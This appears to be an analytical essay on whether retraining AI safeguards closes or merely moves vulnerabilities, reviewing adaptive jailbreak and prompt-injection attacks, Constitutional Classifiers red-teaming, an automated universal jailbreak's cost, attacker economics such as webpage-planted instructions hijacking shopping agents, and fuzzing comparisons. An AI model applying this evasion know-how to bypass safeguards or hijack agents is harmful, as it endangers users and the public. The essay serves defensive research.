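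- Circuit Breakers aims to stop jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.
- StruQ aims to stop prompt injection. The test was whether an attacker could make the model print a particular phrase instead of doing its task, and the attack worked in every case the team tried.
- MetaSecAlign also targets prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools such as email, prepared attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and the adaptive search 96 percent.

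Classifiers that screened inputs did little better, although at least three of the four had been trained on known attacks. The search succeeded against PIGuard 71 percent of the time and against the other three more than 90 percent of the time.

### What the record proves about retraining

These four studies are strong evidence that a defense's success against prepared or poorly adapted attacks means little, but weaker evidence that retraining moves gaps. Testing that claim requires attacking the defense again after retraining it, but in almost every case the study ended with the first successful attack, without retraining the defense on it. Each defense was a fixed target, like a program during a fuzzing campaign, so the objection to drawing conclusions from fuzzing also applies to these studies.

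Many of the defenses also did not involve retraining. Some reworded the prompt, and others blurred the image or checked for a hidden signal. Tramèr and colleagues say they wanted to test whether the original evaluations were sound, and they do not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit.

Still, some of the defenses had been trained on attacks, and we can compare how well those defenses did against a weaker attack and against an adapted one. The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each defense handled correctly.

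| Defense | Attacks used in training | Weaker attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained digit classifier (2017) | Stored, from a first model | 98.5% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign (2025) | Prepared examples | 95% | 4% |
| *k*-Winners Take All (2020) | Fresh, but hampered by hidden gradients | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net (2020) | Fresh, but not averaged over randomness | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, integrated version (2020) | Fresh | 30% | 11% |
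| Asymmetrical training, generative version (2020) | Fresh | 55% | 37% |

The 95 percent figure for MetaSecAlign comes from the 80 test cases that Nasr and colleagues used. Prepared attacks succeeded slightly more often on those cases than in the developers' own test.

The two defenses trained on stored or prepared attacks lost almost all of their apparent robustness. Those trained on fresh attacks usually kept some of it, unless the training attack was failing. *k*-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes gradients almost useless. This badly weakened the attack used in training as well, so the network never trained on the strong attacks it needed. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, but its training attack did not average over that randomness.

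Asymmetrical training was the most careful of the group, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. It trains a separate detector for each class to reject attacked images from other classes. But the training did not require the correct class's detector to keep accepting an image after an attacker had altered it, which the team suggests left a weakness. This is a small example of how an attack used in training can cover one way of failing and miss another.

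Nasr and colleagues make an exception for attacks optimized inside the training loop, but it applies only to the kinds of attack that the loop covers. One of their twelve defenses, DataSentinel, is a detector tuned against an optimizing attacker, using the same min-max form of objective as adversarial training. Its developers reported that it missed almost none of the injections they tried. The reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it in every case and steered the model to the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about what an undefended model would allow. Training against a narrow range of optimized attacks can therefore leave a defense as exposed as training on a fixed list does.

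The closest thing in this record to a before-and-after test is Nasr and colleagues' comparison of the language model Llama-3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of it. They ran the same search against both models, with the same test cases and query limit.

| | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attack succeeds | 35% | 5% |
| Adaptive search succeeds | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |
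| Ordinary tasks completed | 57% | 73% |

This is a re-optimization test of one round of training, and the result is close to what we would expect if retraining only moves gaps. The success rate of prepared attacks fell by a factor of seven, but the search still succeeded in nearly every case. The median number of queries it needed more than doubled, though the medians exclude the few cases where it never succeeded. The fine-tuning used template attacks in a setting without tools, so the comparison partly measures whether the training carried over to agents. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains on the attacks that the search finds.

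The comparison also cannot show whether gaps moved or stayed where they were. If an attack that beats the new model would also have beaten the old one, training failed to close an existing gap. A gap has moved only if some inputs defeat the new model but not the old one. Most of the evidence fits gaps that stayed at least as well as gaps that moved. For the defenses that reworded prompts, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with the defense and those that worked without it.

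The image defenses that did worse than adversarial training alone are better evidence of new weaknesses. ME-Net scored 32 percent, while the same network design with ordinary adversarial training scored more than 40 percent, and *k*-Winners Take All did far worse. Adding those defenses seems to have made the networks easier to attack, but this happened because the defenses combined poorly with the attacks used in training. Repeatedly retraining one unchanged design might not have the same effect.

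In the human contest, 9.3 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. A filter can only block inputs, so the increase more likely reflects who submitted attacks and how hard they tried than new gaps in the defense.

### Protection against one kind of change

One possible reason retraining would move a gap is that the developer has to train against a particular kind of change to the input, and resisting it may require the model to rely on evidence that another kind of change can destroy. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives limited robustness to attacks with other kinds of cap.

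Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data the conflict is unavoidable. A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose that the correct answer *y* is either +1 or −1, and that the model sees two kinds of evidence:

- One strong feature, which always equals *y*.
- Many weak features. Each is mostly noise, but its average is *ηy*, where *η* is a small positive number. Together they are also enough to identify *y* reliably.

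One attacker can change every feature by up to 2*η*. Another can change any features, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2.

The second attacker takes an example whose correct answer is +1 and uses its whole allowance to switch the strong feature from +1 to −1. The weak features still average +*η*. The first attacker takes an example whose correct answer is −1 and whose strong feature is −1, and raises every weak feature by 2*η*, so that they also average +*η*.

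The two attacked examples look statistically identical but have different correct answers, so any answer the model gives is wrong for one of them. Its average error rate across the two attacks therefore cannot fall below 50 percent, however it was trained. A model that relies only on the strong feature resists the first attacker and always fails against the second. If the developer retrains it to rely on the weak features, it resists the second attacker but fails against the first, so in this setting retraining only moves the gap.

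The proof depends on how much each attacker can change. If each could change only half as much, neither could completely reverse the evidence it attacks, and the two sets of attacked examples would no longer match. The result shows that a conflict can exist, but we need experiments to know how severe it is on real data.

Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained against several kinds of change at once were less robust to each kind than networks trained against that kind alone. On MNIST, training against three kinds together gave only about 50 percent accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking rather than a conflict between the three goals.

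Better training has since recovered some of the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combined the different kinds of change within each step of the training attack. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 47 percent accuracy against an attacker who could choose among three kinds, compared with 40.6 percent for earlier methods. Developers can therefore close gaps of several kinds together, but this is harder than closing one, and the protection still covers only the kinds they included.

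### Models that ignore too much

Robust training can also teach a model to ignore changes that should alter its answer. It rewards the model for giving the same answer to every input within some distance of a training example. The problem arises when that distance is large enough to include inputs that belong to another class.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker can change each color value in an image by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then turn every image into the same gray image. A model can give that image only one answer, so on a test with ten equally common classes, its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 10 percent. A model whose answer never changes under such an attack must give every image the same answer.

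Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to spot flawed evaluations. One defense, a group of networks that vote on the answer, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 percent at a limit of 0.5, so they concluded that the original attack must have been failing. With a better attack and a limit of only 0.031, they reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57 percent to below 5 percent. Another defense had a reported accuracy of more than 75 percent on MNIST after an attacker had changed 55 pixels, though changing 25 can be enough to make people see a different digit. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues typically needed to change about 15, roughly the same as for an undefended network.

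The claimed robustness was an illusion in those two cases, but Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied models that were robust. They altered MNIST digits by amounts that the models were supposed to withstand, until human labelers saw a different digit. The models often kept their original answers, which were now wrong. For some models, this was guaranteed by a correct mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter their output. The paper also reports that defenses against ordinary attacks made models worse on these altered digits.

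The gap clearly moves here, because the model is no longer too sensitive to changes that don't matter but is now not sensitive enough to some that do. A replay test would miss these new failures, and so would a re-optimization test that assumes the original label always stays correct.

To avoid this problem, the developer should not require the model to give the same answer at distances where the correct answer may change. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is much smaller than the limits in these examples, so the problem should affect fewer images there. But a single limit for all images is still crude, because some images are closer to another class than others are.

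Similarly, a chatbot trained to refuse every rewording of a dangerous request may also refuse a harmless question that uses most of the same words. Evaluators can catch this failure by testing the retrained model on harmless requests that closely resemble the attacks.

### Errors in high dimensions

A more general argument is that some errors will always remain within an attacker's reach because of how distance works when an input has many dimensions. A small color image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

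Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this with an artificial task in *Adversarial Spheres*. The model has to determine which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. A region that covers a small share of the surface can therefore be near almost every other point on it.

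Suppose that the model misclassifies a fraction *μ* of the inner sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points if they form a single round cap. Even then, half of all points lie within a distance of about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

of an error, where *d* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the formula for randomized smoothing. Any other arrangement puts the errors at least as close.

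| Share of points misclassified | Half of all points lie within this distance of an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |

For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. A developer who retrains the model many times could make errors far rarer and still leave one near most inputs. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained behaved much as the theory predicts. Some made no mistakes on millions of random test points, but a gradient-based search still found errors.

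The argument applies only if the classifier still makes some errors. A perfect classifier exists for this task, since a point can be classified by its distance from the center, and the formula gives no bound for a classifier that makes no errors. The data are also spread evenly over each sphere, which is not true of photographs.

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues extended the argument to a wider range of data. They showed that if the examples of a class are spread out widely enough, and the model assigns enough of the space to other classes, then most of them are either misclassified or close to an input that is. The theorem applies to every classifier, however it was trained.

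The bound is weaker for more concentrated data, and natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. A large number of dimensions does not by itself make a model vulnerable, as Shafahi and colleagues illustrate by enlarging MNIST digits. If each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, the number of dimensions quadruples. All Euclidean distances between digits double, and so does the length of the change that an attacker needs. Relative to the distances between digits, that change is the same size as before, so the model is exactly as hard to defend.

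Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure this effect on real image data sets and found that it could not fully explain how vulnerable existing classifiers were. The classifiers were less robust than the estimated limit allowed, so better training might close some of the remaining gaps.

The geometric results are also hard to apply to chatbots because they depend on a measure of distance, which text lacks. Even for images, they describe a limit on all classifiers, not the effect of retraining one. A model could be far from that limit, and each round of retraining might then remove many more errors than it introduces.

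## The case that retraining raises the price of an attack

On the third view, a retrained model will always have some inputs that defeat it, but finding one can cost more than it is worth. Developers often describe their defenses this way. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) presents the protections around the company's Gemini models as a way to make attacks harder, so that attackers have to spend more or use methods that are easier to detect.

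On this view, retraining can be worthwhile even if most attacks still succeed eventually. For example, MetaSecAlign's fine-tuning did little to stop Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search, but it more than doubled the number of queries a typical successful attack needed. Whether that increase matters depends on how many queries the attacker is willing to make.

### Cost per try, chance of success and value

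If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker can expect to pay *c*/*p* for one success. If a success is worth *V* to her, the attack pays only when

$$V > \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose a fraudster plants instructions on webpages to make shopping agents send her money. Each try costs her 10 cents, and each success brings in $40 (both numbers are invented).

| | Before retraining | After retraining | After retraining, with a search tool |
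|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per try | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected cost of one success | $5 | $100 | $10 |
| Gain or loss per success | +$35 | –$60 | +$30 |
| One-time cost | – | – | $300 |

The retrained agent still has an exploitable set, but a fraudster who can make only $40 has no reason to search it. Someone who expects $10,000 from a single success would keep searching. In the last column, the fraudster pays $300 for a tool that finds better attacks. She earns that back after ten successes and profits from every one after that. A large one-time cost therefore does little to deter an attacker who plans many attacks, and it doesn't deter one who gets the tool free from someone else.

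Retraining mainly lowers *p*. A developer can also raise *c*, for example by closing accounts that send suspicious requests, or lower *V* by limiting what an agent may do without the user's approval. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses similar quantities in its four proposed criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Two concern value, namely how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works for. The other two are closer to cost, and cover how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack and how easily other people can obtain it.

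### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how much effort it takes to break one of its safeguards. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Their "constitution" is a list of principles that define which content is allowed. Claude uses the list to write many example prompts and answers. The developers translate some of these, rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, and then train the classifiers on the full set. The safeguard suits repeated retraining because the developers can revise the constitution and generate new training data when a new kind of attack appears.

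Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak a prototype of the classifiers. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built an updated version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent with them. The updated version added 23.7 percent to computing costs. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

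In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that two features of the demo helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. They also had a fixed target, as a fuzzer does, because Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. The 3,700 hours are therefore a rough estimate of the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak when the developer does not respond.

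Two kinds of attack still worked in further testing. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and has the model put them back together. In the other, the model disguises its answer to look harmless to a classifier that sees only the output. Both worked because the first system judged inputs and outputs separately.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes the redesign. The developers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half but increased computing costs by 50 percent. To bring the cost down, they arranged the classifiers in a cascade:

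1. A probe, which is a small and very cheap classifier, checks every exchange. It reads the internal activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes an answer.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines it too, and the system combines the two judgments to decide whether to block the answer.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads only to a second check, not to a refusal. Anthropic also found that the probe and the larger classifier each catch some attacks that the other misses.

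| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 points more than without it | 0.05% |
| Human testing | about 3,700 hours (public demo) | about 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found in that testing | 1 | 0 |

A developer is unlikely to keep a safeguard that is too slow or refuses too many requests, so the lower overhead and refusal rate matter. Anthropic calculates that refusals fell by 87 percent, though the earlier figure of 0.38 points is uncertain.

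The claim about universal jailbreaks is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the successor, reports that no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that worked on seven questions, or produced vaguer answers, would not count. The red-teamers did find one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which Anthropic reports as the lowest rate for any technique it has evaluated.

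The 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak also don't show that jailbreaks became harder to find. If testers found one every 3,700 hours on average, as in the demo, they would still have about a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Even if they averaged one every 570 hours, they would find none about 5 percent of the time. These calculations are rough because the two groups of testers differed in skill and worked under different conditions. The drop in the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is better evidence of improvement.

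### What outside testers found

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The search cost about $330 and used 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, and cost about $210 and used 800,000 queries against the GPT-5 classifier. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty program.

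The costs don't include the months the institute spent developing the method, or the several weeks a researcher at a leading AI company needed to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. They also don't reflect the risk of a ban, because the search ran on exempt accounts. The provider would probably have closed a standard account after so many blocked requests.

The attack also worked on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful biology prompts, and the attack got past the latest deployed classifier 92 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic's January claim is therefore best read as a record of what its red-teamers found, and a better-equipped attacker could do more.

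The same paper also found that the attack that best evaded the classifier reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5 percent. This weakens the hope that jailbreaks will be worth little because they make the model less capable. Some jailbreaks do have a larger effect. Anthropic found that certain ones lowered Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent.

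Expert working time is another measure of how hard an attack is. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

The increase is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining. The institute does not name the two systems, and it attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, so much of the increase may reflect the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up. If someone publishes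 the new jailbreak, the next attacker will again need only minutes until the developer blocks it.

Seven hours is also less than a day's work for one expert, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it needed five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found that how well a model resisted attacks had almost no relationship to how capable it was. Resistance depended mostly on how much effort developers had put into their defenses, which suggests that they can make attacks harder if they choose to.

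A later test gives little sign that attacks have kept getting harder. In spring 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Because this test covered a different kind of misuse, the six-hour figure can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series.

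Anthropic's Fable 5 is a clearer example of retraining after a successful attack. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That result is close to a replay test and does not measure how long it would take to find a new bypass. Anthropic also argues that the original bypass gave attackers little advantage, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

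Bengio and colleagues found that prompt injection attackers succeed about half the time in ten tries. How much effort that implies depends on how success varies across targets. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7 percent, and an attacker would need 15 tries on average, which is very little effort. The same result could also arise if half the targets could be breached almost immediately and the other half not at all, in which case extra tries would be useless. To distinguish the two cases, evaluators need to report how the success rate changes beyond ten tries.

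### Compute for attack and for training

Comparisons between commercial systems cannot show how much of a price increase comes from retraining. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this directly by training language models of different sizes against attacks and recording how much compute each side used. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tests used the models as classifiers, for example to recognize spam, because this makes it clear whether an attack has succeeded.

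In each round of training, the researchers added 200 new attacks against the current model to a pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds. More rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. The training also protected against a stronger version of the same attack.

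The attacker could still succeed more often by spending more. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much attack compute, *A*, was needed for a 2 percent success rate after the defender had spent an amount *D* on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size roughly follow a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = kD^{s}$$

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* depends on the model. If *s* were 1, doubling the training compute would also double the compute an attacker needed. For every model size in the study, *s* was below 1, so when both sides doubled their spending, attacks succeeded more often. With an invented slope of 0.5, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much to make an attack 10 times as expensive. The slope was even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

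This gives the attacker an advantage in how fast each side's compute has to grow, but the defender may still use less in total. On the spam task, attacks that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each example succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10 percent of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, about as much as ten such attacks. The defender does this training once, while this attacker has to run a new search for every example. Using 1,000 times as much compute for adversarial training would still take only 1 percent of the pretraining compute. With a slope of 0.5, an attack would then need about 32 times as much compute.

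With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round used more compute. For the same amount of training compute, larger models also took more compute to attack. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another with about a fiftieth as many parameters.

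The forecast for very large models extrapolates from models that are small by current standards, and attackers also have more to gain from breaking a more capable model. But Howe and colleagues generated their training attacks with GCG and acknowledge that more efficient methods might improve the slope for the defender. They also did not test adversarial training together with other safeguards, which is how companies usually deploy it.

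### Automated attackers lower the price

Critics can argue that AI systems are making attacks cheaper, so a price that is high today may soon be low. The two searches against Constitutional Classifiers show how large the effect could be. Assuming the public demo participants' time was worth $30 an hour, the 3,700 hours that led to one universal jailbreak cost $111,000. The automated search cost $330. It used about twice as many queries as the demo had chats, so the saving came almost entirely from a lower cost per try.

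Months of expert development could easily cost more than $111,000, so the first automated jailbreak may have been no cheaper than the human one. A second automated jailbreak would be far cheaper, because the attacker could reuse the method. The institute withheld its code and some details of the algorithm, which keeps the one-time development cost high for other attackers. That protection will weaken if AI systems learn to do the development work.

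Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that the resources needed to get around safeguards are falling relative to those needed to build and maintain them. Their main example is data poisoning, in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. Data poisoning is a different kind of attack from jailbreaking, so it only indirectly supports the claim that jailbreaks are taking fewer resources.

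Automation also helps defenders, as in OpenAI's loop for Atlas. Human skill is still needed, since the participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest together did better than the automated search.

A search that needs 660,000 queries is also conspicuous. Suppose that the classifier blocks half of them, that the provider closes an account after 50 blocked requests, and that each new account costs the attacker $10. The attacker would need 6,600 accounts, and the price of the search would rise from $330 to more than $66,000. Only the number of queries and the $330 are real figures, but the example shows why the UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. The institute expects that this attack would be difficult to stop by improving the classifiers alone. Detecting the search, which increases *c*, is the most promising way to raise the price in this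 case, and retraining contributes less.

### One success and offline search

Raising the average effort an attack takes offers less protection when a single success does great harm. Suppose that each try has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and that 10,000 people make 200 tries each. Each person is very likely to fail, and perhaps none will think the search worth continuing. Yet there is an 86 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can share the jailbreak with everyone else. The developer therefore has to consider the combined effort of all attackers as well as how much effort one attacker can make. Some attackers may also value success so highly that no realistic amount of effort would deter them.

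This objection is serious for universal jailbreaks that give access to dangerous knowledge, but weaker for ordinary fraud. A fraudster has to succeed repeatedly to make money, and the developer may notice and block the method before she has recovered her costs. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one low-risk behavior also does much less damage than a universal one, even if it is just as easy to find.

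The other difficulty is that some attackers can search where the developer cannot see or respond. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, anyone can download it and attack it in private without paying for accounts or risking a ban. They can also switch off separate monitoring systems and cheaply train away the model's refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The developer can release a safer version but cannot retrain the copies people already have, so each copy remains a fixed target.

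Keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent offline search. Carlini and Wagner got past a protected digit classifier by developing the attack on a substitute they had trained themselves. If an attacker could do the same with a modern chatbot's safeguards, they would only have to send the finished attack to the real system, and monitoring would make the attack only slightly harder. But that classifier was far simpler than a chatbot, and the institute's automated search still needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the real systems.

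The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards are useful even if they cannot prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so a dangerous capability is likely to become available without safeguards eventually. Safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay this, giving governments and companies time to use the same capability to prepare for attacks.

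## Do patches close gaps in software?

A program stays the same during a fuzzing campaign. Afterwards developers patch the flaws it found, and the next campaign tests the new build. This cycle has a much longer history in software than in AI safeguards, and we can check whether the patches closed gaps or moved them. A fall in new findings can mean either that the program has improved or that the search has already found what it can, so we first need to know how quickly new findings decline when nobody patches the program.

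### How discovery slows against a fixed build

Böhme's species model, which estimates the chance that the next input finds something new, can also estimate how many behaviors a fuzzer would find if it ran forever. Suppose that the fuzzer has found *S* behaviors so far, *f*₁ of them exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice. The estimated total is

$$\hat{S} \approx S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If the fuzzer has triggered many behaviors only once, there are probably many more that it has never triggered. As the search nears its end, the fuzzer triggers the rare behaviors again, so the number triggered exactly once (*f*₁) falls and the estimated total approaches the number already found.

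In Böhme's week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had found 4,944 execution paths after 12 hours, of which it had seen 447 only once and 70 twice. The formula put the total at about 6,370, so AFL seemed to have found 78 percent of the paths. After 24 hours the estimated share was 98 percent, and the other six days added only about two points. By the end of the week the estimated total had dropped to 5,408, which means that AFL had found about 91 percent of the paths at the 12-hour mark. The early estimate of AFL's progress was too low, but it correctly indicated that the search was slowing down.

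A slow search can also speed up without warning. Ten minutes into the same experiment, AFL had executed 70.5 percent of the program's statements, and the model forecast 71.7 percent for minute 15. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, because AFL concentrates on its latest finds and one of them can lead it to a new part of the program.

Adding computing power to fuzzing brings diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU-years of data from two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice the machines finds the same flaws in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to crash 166 of the programs fell from almost six hours to under a minute. But when the time is fixed, each doubling of the number of machines finds only about as many additional flaws as the previous doubling. On some programs, the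 gains were even smaller.

Suppose a program has one flaw that a random input has a one in a million chance of triggering, another with a chance of one in 10 million, a third with one in 100 million, and so on. Ten times as many inputs will reveal about one more flaw, and finding the next will take ten times as many again. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines and finds five more in a month with 2.5 million. Once it has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

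Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by taking the records of ordinary campaigns and dividing the times by the number of machines. This assumes that machines share their finds instantly and without overhead, which they regard as optimistic. However, *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a well-coordinated group of fuzzers achieved a speedup greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this may threaten the law. The law concerns the same fuzzer running faster, though, and a coordinated group is arguably a better fuzzer as well as a faster one. In a seven-day experiment cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the fuzzers' code coverage tended to grow with the logarithm of time, which is in line with the law.

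Human searchers seem to slow down much less. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the number of new flaws found per week, after *t* weeks of searching, as

$$R = C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* reflects the initial rate of discovery, and *α* reflects how quickly that rate falls. The total approaches a ceiling if *α* is above 1, but the formula sets no ceiling if *α* is 1 or less. When *α* is exactly 1, the total grows with the logarithm of time, which is Böhme and Falk's result.

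Based on published experiments, Lohn and Jackson took *α* to be between 2 and 4 for simple mutational fuzzers, which alter sample inputs at random without coverage feedback. It was about 0.4 for the people in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The table applies the formula with their starting rates of 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the people, and an *α* of 3 for the fuzzer.

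| | Mutational fuzzer | Bug bounty participants |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws per week after one year | 0.0006 | 1.2 |
| New flaws per week after ten years | less than 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Found from week 1 to the end of year 1 | 43 | 97 |
| Found from week 1 to the end of year 10 | 43 | 416 |

The fuzzer finds flaws faster at first but is nearly finished within months, while people keep finding them for a decade. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because the two rates come from different software and because a bounty program attracts new participants with new ideas, while a fuzzer keeps the same methods. This last difference probably also explains why *α* is so much lower for people.

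### What a quiet fuzzer certifies

When a fuzzer stops finding flaws, we know only that the build holds up against that fuzzer. Böhme notes that his own statistics likewise apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds using its mutation rules. His model assigns zero probability to a flaw that needs any other input, even if a person could easily trigger it.

The fuzzer must also detect the failures it causes. A standard memory checker detects a program writing past the end of a buffer, but Böhme points out that a fuzzer could carry out a privilege escalation attack, in which a user gains rights they should not have, and record it as an ordinary run. He also describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

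Evaluations of safeguards have the same limits, so they need to include tests that use new methods. Such a test is now happening naturally in software, where AI systems have started to search code that fuzzers had already covered.

Lohn and Jackson considered this possibility in 2022. They compared an AI system that searches as people do but ten times faster with one that starts at human speed but has an *α* ten times smaller, so it hardly slows down. By their formula, the second would find about 270 flaws between the first week and the end of the first year, compared with 97 for people. A faster search may find more at the start, but the more creative one always overtakes it eventually. They warned that a more creative search could help attackers more than defenders, because it keeps finding flaws in software that people already use. A fast search that soon stops finding much can remove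 the easy flaws before release.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found old flaws in heavily fuzzed code, and Mozilla reported AI-found flaws in its Firefox browser. The old flaws were present during earlier fuzzing campaigns, so they came to light because the search method changed, not the code. Such finds support the claim that when a fuzzer stops finding flaws, this is little evidence that other methods would find none. They don't show whether AI systems will keep finding flaws at a steady rate or will slow down, as fuzzers do, after finding the ones within their reach.

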